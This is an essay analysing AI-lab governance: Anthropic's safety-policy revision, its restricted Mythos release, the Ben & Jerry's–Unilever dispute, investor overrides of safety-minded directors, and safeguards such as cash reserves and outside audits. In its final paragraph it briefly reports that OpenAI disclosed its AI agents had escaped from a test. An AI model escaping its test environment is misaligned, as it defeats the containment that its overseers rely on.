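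Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In February, the directors elected by the trust were not yet a majority of the board. No public account describes what Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director, thought of the change.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
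|---|---|---|
| Competition | Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace | Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" |
| Leaders' judgement | They thought the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous | Their judgement was partly about competitors, so this overlaps with the first explanation |
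| Government | The change came in the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum, and Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation | The Pentagon's demands concerned permitted uses of Claude, and Anthropic rejected them two days later |
| Investors | Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, and a promise to pause could reduce the value of its shares | No account describes an investor asking for the change |

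The evidence best supports competition, as Anthropic's leaders saw it, as the explanation. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost, an Indian news site, quotes a similar explanation from the company citing "heightened competition". These are the company's own reasons, and a company under pressure from investors would be unlikely to admit it. But they are at least consistent with what it did later. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October registration statement that the company still won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

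The headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* connects the change to the Pentagon's threats, but the reasons given in the article concern competitors. A comprehensive rewrite would also have taken much longer than the few days of the ultimatum. A link to the February funding round has even less support, because the dates are the only evidence for it. Something like a funding condition or a message from an investor about the pause would make the link convincing.

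Competition and investor pressure are partly linked, because one reason a lab fears falling behind is that investors may prefer to fund the leader. Anthropic's leaders could have anticipated this and given way without any investor mentioning it, but nothing in the published explanations shows that they did.

### What the change does to later disputes

A public promise can help a board resist pressure. In the earlier example, a board gave up a delay worth 6 because its only supplier could impose a loss of 8. If ending the delay had also broken a promise and lost the board 3 in trust, giving way would have meant a total loss of 9, so the board would have held out. Williams and Freund likewise argue that the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. By removing it, Anthropic made its board somewhat easier for anyone to pressure,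 whether or not an investor wanted that.

The protection may have been weak. Anthropic could change the policy whenever its board agreed, and Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They disliked the revision at first but came to prefer honesty about the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

The new policy also gives the trust a role beyond its rights as a shareholder. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and inform the board and the trust afterwards. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its model would add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the trust must both approve the report justifying the decision. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the right to demand an outside review of any such report and to approve the reviewers.

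These rights matter because Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision on a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who had not seen "any explicit mandate" that the decision go to the board. The policy partly addresses this, but it is voluntary. The board can also take away the trust's new rights without the trust's consent, though it must consult the trust first.

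### Keeping Mythos from the public

Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced it in April but withheld it from general sale. The company set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were among the first participants, and each supplied Anthropic, owned part of it, or both.

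The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 had removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal risk category. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it might pause development or release even where the policy did not oblige it to. It chose to restrict Mythos less than two months after giving up its general promise to pause.

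The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release. If so, they had influence over a safety decision without using their power to replace directors. It isn't clear that they changed the outcome, because Anthropic's managers may already have planned to restrict the model. An earlier plan for a general release, followed by objections from the trustees, would be much better evidence that they did.

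Anthropic gave up the most revenue. It missed out on sales to ordinary customers and promised participants up to $100 million of free use. The loss may have been smaller than it looks, because Anthropic was short of computing power and could not have served every customer who wanted such a model. The shortage could also be part of the reason for the restriction.

The effect on investors depended on whether they took part. Cloud companies lost some of their fees from selling Claude. If a general release would have brought in another $2 billion over six months, with 48% of it sold through cloud marketplaces at a 20% fee, the cloud companies would have lost about $190 million in total. In return, they could look for weaknesses in their own systems before criminals did, and preventing a single serious break-in at a large cloud company might be worth more than the lost fees. Google and Microsoft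 also got an early look at a competitor's best model.

A venture capital firm had no cloud service to protect, so it bore its share of the lost revenue and gained only if the restriction prevented a disaster or improved Anthropic's reputation. Amazon and Google might therefore have favoured a limited release while purely financial investors opposed it, but their interests alone don't show that either group said anything to Anthropic.

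No public evidence shows that an investor asked for the restriction or resisted it. Competition would normally favour a wider release, though a restricted launch also advertised how capable the model was. The government had an obvious interest in a model that could break into computer systems, and officials' concerns may have reinforced the company's caution. Most likely, Anthropic's leaders restricted the release on their own judgement, perhaps with encouragement from the trustees. This explanation is less certain than the one for the Pentagon dispute, where Amodei explained his reasons in public and kept to his decision after the government punished the company for it.

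## Should investors be able to remove directors who put safety first?

No public record shows investors voting out an AI developer's directors for delaying or restricting a model. The nearest precedent with a full record is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors defied its owner, Unilever, in 2021. Unilever reversed their decision within a year without removing any of them.

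### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and gave it a progressive social mission. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and Unilever bought the company in 2000. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an 11-member board that it would not control. According to Fried and Reiter, who reconstruct the arrangement from contracts and court filings, Unilever filled two seats, one with the chief executive. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only those nine could remove any of them.

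The contracts divided power by subject. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity, and they chose which charities received the company's donations. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance, operations and anything the contracts did not assign to the board. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the directors had specific rights and Unilever had the residual rights.

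Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The board says it persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open in 2008 by objecting that closing it would conflict with the social mission.

In July 2021 Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, told Unilever that Ben & Jerry's would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. Israeli law did not let the licensee sell in some places and refuse to sell in others, so in practice leaving the territory would have meant leaving Israel. But the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that Ben & Jerry's would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The independent directors publicly objected to this promise.

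In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit from the licensee by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territory, so he no longer needed Ben & Jerry's to renew anything. The directors sued Unilever for giving away part of the brand they were supposed to protect, but they settled that December, so no court decided whether Unilever had the right to do this.

The directors' lawsuit led Unilever to commit $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and, later, $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. Fried and Reiter regard these payments as the result of hold-up by the directors, a tactic investors can also use against a board.

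The dispute soon resumed over which groups should get the money and what Ben & Jerry's could say in public. In June 2025 Unilever stopped paying about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the trustees had resisted an audit. It then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years. The limit covered years already served, so Mittal and two others had to leave. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. In July 2026 the foundation warned that its operations were at risk, although Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

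The directors had gone back to court and mostly lost. Stempel (2026), in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, reports that in August a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. The judge read the merger agreement as giving the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over how directors are appointed and removed. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules. Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that Cohen believes the company added them improperly and that the company disputes this.

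Unilever never had an override, but it did not need one because it controlled the chief executive, the assets that the licensee wanted and the foundation's income. Magnum later changed the rules on who could be a director. A safety committee's right to halt an AI model could fail in much the same way if an investor already has its own licensed copy. The judge's ruling also suggests that guardians need an explicit right to sue, or an outsider who can sue for them, as California's attorney general can at OpenAI.

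### The argument for an override

Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson, that self-appointed guardians can be "worse than useless". They call them "agents without principals". Investors cannot dismiss them, and no bonus scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that well enough. Most critics expect such guardians to give way too easily, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, and so harm both investors and their own mission. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territory but ended up with a seller who could continue there indefinitely. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors endangered the company by dismissing Sam Altman, and all but one of those who had voted to remove him then lost their seats.

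They don't think every company under a foundation or trust runs this risk. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey needs the company's dividends to run a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs its drug company's dividends to pay for medical research, so both want profits, as investors do. Mission-minded bodies also control Patagonia and Bosch, but those companies have no outside investors. At OpenAI and Anthropic, pursuing the mission may mean giving up investors' profits.

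Fried and Reiter propose a "kill switch", a supermajority override like the one Anthropic adopted in 2023. It should work mainly as a deterrent, because guardians who know that a large majority of shareholders can remove them will avoid decisions that nearly all shareholders would consider unreasonable. They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really in danger, since most would probably agree with the guardians and the others might fear public criticism or government intervention.

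This is plausible for a danger that threatens everyone, but less so for one that mostly threatens people other than the investors. Suppose a delay costs investors $80 million. Overriding the guardians would cost them $30 million in bad publicity, and they would bear 1% of any harm to the public.

| Expected public harm that the delay prevents | Investors' own share of it | Do investors override? | Is that best for everyone together? |
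|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the alarming test was faulty | None | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion | $10 million | Yes | No |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | No | Yes |

With these numbers, a delay is worthwhile if it prevents more than $80 million of expected harm, but investors would override any delay that prevented less than $5 billion. This gap would be smaller if the publicity cost more, or if the investors were large funds with shares in most of the companies an accident would damage.

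Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an investor override makes guardians more likely to do too little, and that they don't know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove. Their case is strongest as advice to investors. They expected other companies that install guardians to copy Anthropic's override. But Anthropic has since taken that power away from investors and seems to have given it to the founders and employees.

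### What two crises can prove

Fried and Reiter found only two companies with guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a crisis. But Ben & Jerry's had operated this way for 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI for more than four. Two crises in about 25 years of operation are consistent with a true rate of anything from one a century to one every three or four years. Ordinary boards also have destructive fights with owners and chief executives, and Fried and Reiter do not compare how often such fights happen with and without these guardians.

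The harm to Unilever is also hard to measure. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results, and an article that Fried and Reiter cite blames rising commodity prices. The boycott was also not the only reason the chief executive left, since Unilever had recently failed in a large takeover bid. The clearest harms were the lawsuits and the decision by at least six American states to sell their pension funds' Unilever holdings. New York's fund held $111 million of shares in a company worth about $150 billion. Fried was not a complete outsider, since the paper discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

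Fried and Reiter's reading of OpenAI is more doubtful. The directors' complaints were mostly about Altman's honesty, and Fried and Reiter concede that safety may not have been the real motive. They write that the episode almost wiped out OpenAI's investors. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that three months later an investor bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Fried and Reiter also suggest that OpenAI became less safe because Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever eventually left to found competitors. But both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and the nonprofit kept its powers, which its safety committee has since used to delay releases.

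In both cases the mission suffered because the guardians lost. Unilever arranged permanent sales in Israel because it still had enough power to overrule Ben & Jerry's directors, not because the directors had too much. If Unilever could also have removed the directors, it would probably have got the same result sooner. An override would have helped the mission only by deterring the directors from acting in the first place.

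The ice cream example is also a poor guide to how much a guardian's mistake matters at an AI company. If a boycott fails, the product stays on sale. Needlessly halting an AI model might cost investors billions, and wrongly releasing one might do irreversible harm. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could be a major threat to humanity, but they argue that guardians at one or two companies will achieve little because competitors will take up whatever profitable work those companies abandon. This is a good reason not to rely on guardians alone, but letting investors override them would not stop competitors from taking up that work.

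### Guardians who do too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes the more common criticism that guardians will give way. It starts from a theory by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. A bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and raise its profits by making it "dirty". Each shareholder knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome, so even those who would rather keep the company clean accept the offer. Managers who fear such a bid make the company dirty themselves. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift.

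The usual defence is to weaken the shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The chapter argues that the two companies protected themselves against the wrong people, because employees and suppliers who own shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders", are a greater danger. Salaried workers normally want a stable employer, but workers with shares may gain more from a risky success than they would lose from a failure. Superstakeholders can also stop the company from functioning, which ordinary shareholders cannot do. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

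This explains much of what happened at OpenAI that November, but employees with valuable shares don't always push for profit, and their beliefs seem to matter too. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the risk of alienating its staff gave the company a reason to refuse a customer's terms.

Roberto Tallarita, the legal scholar who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, emphasises the companies' need for cash. Fried and Reiter quote his prediction that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". Anthropic's original trust agreement also left a gap in enforcement. It let some shareholders sue trustees who neglected their duties, but as the Harvard chapter points out, shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for being too lenient with a profitable model.

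Directors who put safety first can do too little for years and then overreact within a week. Letting investors override them addresses only the overreaction, and it makes directors even more reluctant to act when they should. On the present evidence, investors can reasonably want this power, but granting it would do the public more harm than good.

Other checks could deal with bad guardians with fewer drawbacks. A court or an independent panel could remove a guardian for dishonesty, a conflict of interest or persistent neglect. Term limits that everyone agreed to at the start would keep one person from dominating a board for decades, without letting an owner choose when they took effect, as Magnum did. Neither check would stop an honest and diligent guardian from making a bad decision. But investors who could remove that guardian could also remove one whose good decision cost them money.

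### Why few start-ups could copy these boards

Weiss asks whether governments should encourage or require other AI companies to adopt structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Weiss uses "aligned structuring" to mean dividing control and profits so that the public interest takes priority over profit in decisions about AI. In practice, this has meant giving control to outsiders with no financial stake, capping profits and choosing an unusual legal form. Such a structure is good policy only if it changes decisions and doesn't drive away so much money and talent that the public loses more than it gains. Weiss doubts that the best-known versions meet either condition.

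A profit cap may even backfire. Extra safety work often means giving up money now in return for a company that may be worth more later. Owners with little claim on those later gains have less reason to accept this.

Weiss thinks the costs are too high for most AI start-ups, and they would probably be hardest to bear for a start-up without famous founders. OpenAI's early backers included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, and Anthropic's founders were already known for their work at OpenAI. Investors who are eager for a share of such a company may accept unusual terms.

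An unknown founder has less to bargain with. Suppose a start-up needs $5 million and investors would normally value it at $20 million including that money, so they would get 25% of the shares. If they could neither elect a director nor help to replace a bad chief executive, they might value it at $15 million and demand a third, or refuse to invest. The shares the founder offers to engineers would be worth less too. The size of this discount is a guess, but even a founder who cares about safety might choose an ordinary board to avoid it.

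A government could apply the requirement only to large developers. But by the time a developer is large, its investors already have contractual rights, and they would want something in return for giving them up.

### Safeguards and the levers they block

Weiss advises policymakers to examine how power is actually distributed, beyond formal structures. For a safety decision, this means checking which kind of pressure each safeguard prevents.

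| Safeguard | Pressure it blocks | What an investor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Voting directors out | Withhold money or chips, or hire the staff |
| A cash reserve for a pause | Withholding funds | Cut off chips that money cannot quickly replace |
| Several compute suppliers | One supplier's threat to stop service | Exploit a general shortage of chips |
| Funding that does not depend on release dates | Withholding an instalment because of a delay | Set a revenue target that a delay would miss |
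| Staff shares that keep their value during a pause | Employees' fear of losing their savings | Offer the staff more money |
| Published investor agreements | Use of secret rights | Apply pressure in private conversations |

Non-voting shares are the easiest of these safeguards to adopt and probably the weakest. Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI in 2023 but still helped to reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. Unilever owned every share in Ben & Jerry's but could not elect most of its board, and still got its way by other means.

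A lab can estimate the cash reserve it needs to get through a pause. If it spends $400 million a month and a pause would cut its monthly revenue from $350 million to $200 million, it would use up $200 million a month, or $1.2 billion over six months. A lab worth $40 billion could raise that by selling about 3% of the company. Keeping the money is harder, because managers will always see good uses for it. A rule requiring the guardians' consent before the reserve falls below $1.2 billion would help. Anthropic has far more cash than it would need for a pause today but plans to spend most of it on computing power, so such a rule might be the most useful safeguard it could add.

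Additional suppliers help only if they have chips to spare. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of a lab's computing power and one withdraws. If the other two can each provide 10% more, the lab keeps about 73% of its capacity. That may be enough to serve most customers while the lab looks for a replacement, but not to train a large new model at the same time.

Funding contracts could suspend their deadlines during a safety pause. For example, a revenue target could exclude any quarter in which the lab had withdrawn a model for safety reasons. But a lab about to miss its target for commercial reasons would then be tempted to claim a safety problem. Investors would reasonably want an outsider to confirm the danger, much as Microsoft wanted independent experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI.

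Shares can keep vesting during a pause. Employees worry more that their shares will lose value or that the company will cancel a planned sale, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A lab could promise that the next sale will go ahead at a minimum price. If it guaranteed 1,000 employees $1 million each, the promise could cost up to $1 billion when revenue was falling. Vesting shares faster would be a mistake, because employees lose less by leaving once they own their shares.

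The Harvard chapter suggests giving employees more shares if their company meets safety goals and avoids accidents. But it notes that somebody has to measure safety, and it cites research that found executives almost always meet similar environmental and social goals. It also notes that a three-year award does little about a danger that may take ten years to appear.

Its other suggestion is special debt, such as bonds that a company need not repay if it keeps to its social goals. Abandoning those goals would therefore cost its shareholders money. The company could use the proceeds from the bonds to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. But few investors would buy bonds that are repaid only if the company fails to keep to its goals.

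Publishing investor agreements gives guardians, employees and officials time to prepare, without taking away anyone's rights. The UK competition authority did not notice Google's consultation rights at Anthropic for 18 months. But full publication could show an investor exactly how long a lab can survive without its money, and therefore how long to hold out. A lab could publish the conditions attached to its funding and show the exact figures only to its guardians and regulators.

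### Legal duties outside the charter

All these safeguards protect the board of one company, and they lose much of their value if the work moves elsewhere. If the law requires every developer to pass the same test before releasing a model, a company that hires the staff away or an investor that has its own copy of the model has to pass it too, so the board's delay keeps most of its value. Such a law also reduces the problem of competitors taking up abandoned projects, at least where it applies.

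Tallarita thinks that good corporate governance can help for a while, but that the government should "quickly recognize its inevitable role in AI safety" (quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*). Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also stresses "the enduring importance of external regulation" of companies' use of AI and warns against letting corporations undermine it.

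A state safety law can require developers to publish a safety policy, run certain tests or report serious incidents. Directors can then tell an investor who wants them to skip a required test that doing so would be illegal. Neither shareholders nor a new owner can remove these duties by changing the charter or bylaws.

But a law, like a contract, has gaps because its drafters can't foresee every case. Legislators can require tests for known dangers but can hardly require the extra six weeks that a board might want because one result looks odd. An investor can still press the board to do only the legal minimum. If the law only makes a developer follow its own safety policy, the board can weaken the policy first. Anthropic weakened its policy when it dropped its general promise to pause.

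Outside audits help most with the lack of information that made OpenAI's 2023 board so dependent on its chief executive. An auditor who reports directly to the guardians can tell them whether a safety review took place and what it found. But auditors may hesitate to criticise managers who can replace them, and checking that a test happened is easier than judging whether a new kind of model is safe. Audits also do not provide the money or chips that a lab needs to get through a pause.

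The law can also be slow. Tallarita thinks state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly. California's attorney general sued OpenAI about four months after the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's board gave in to pressure after four days. A legal duty can help a board under that kind of pressure only if it is clear enough for the company's own lawyers to apply on the first day.
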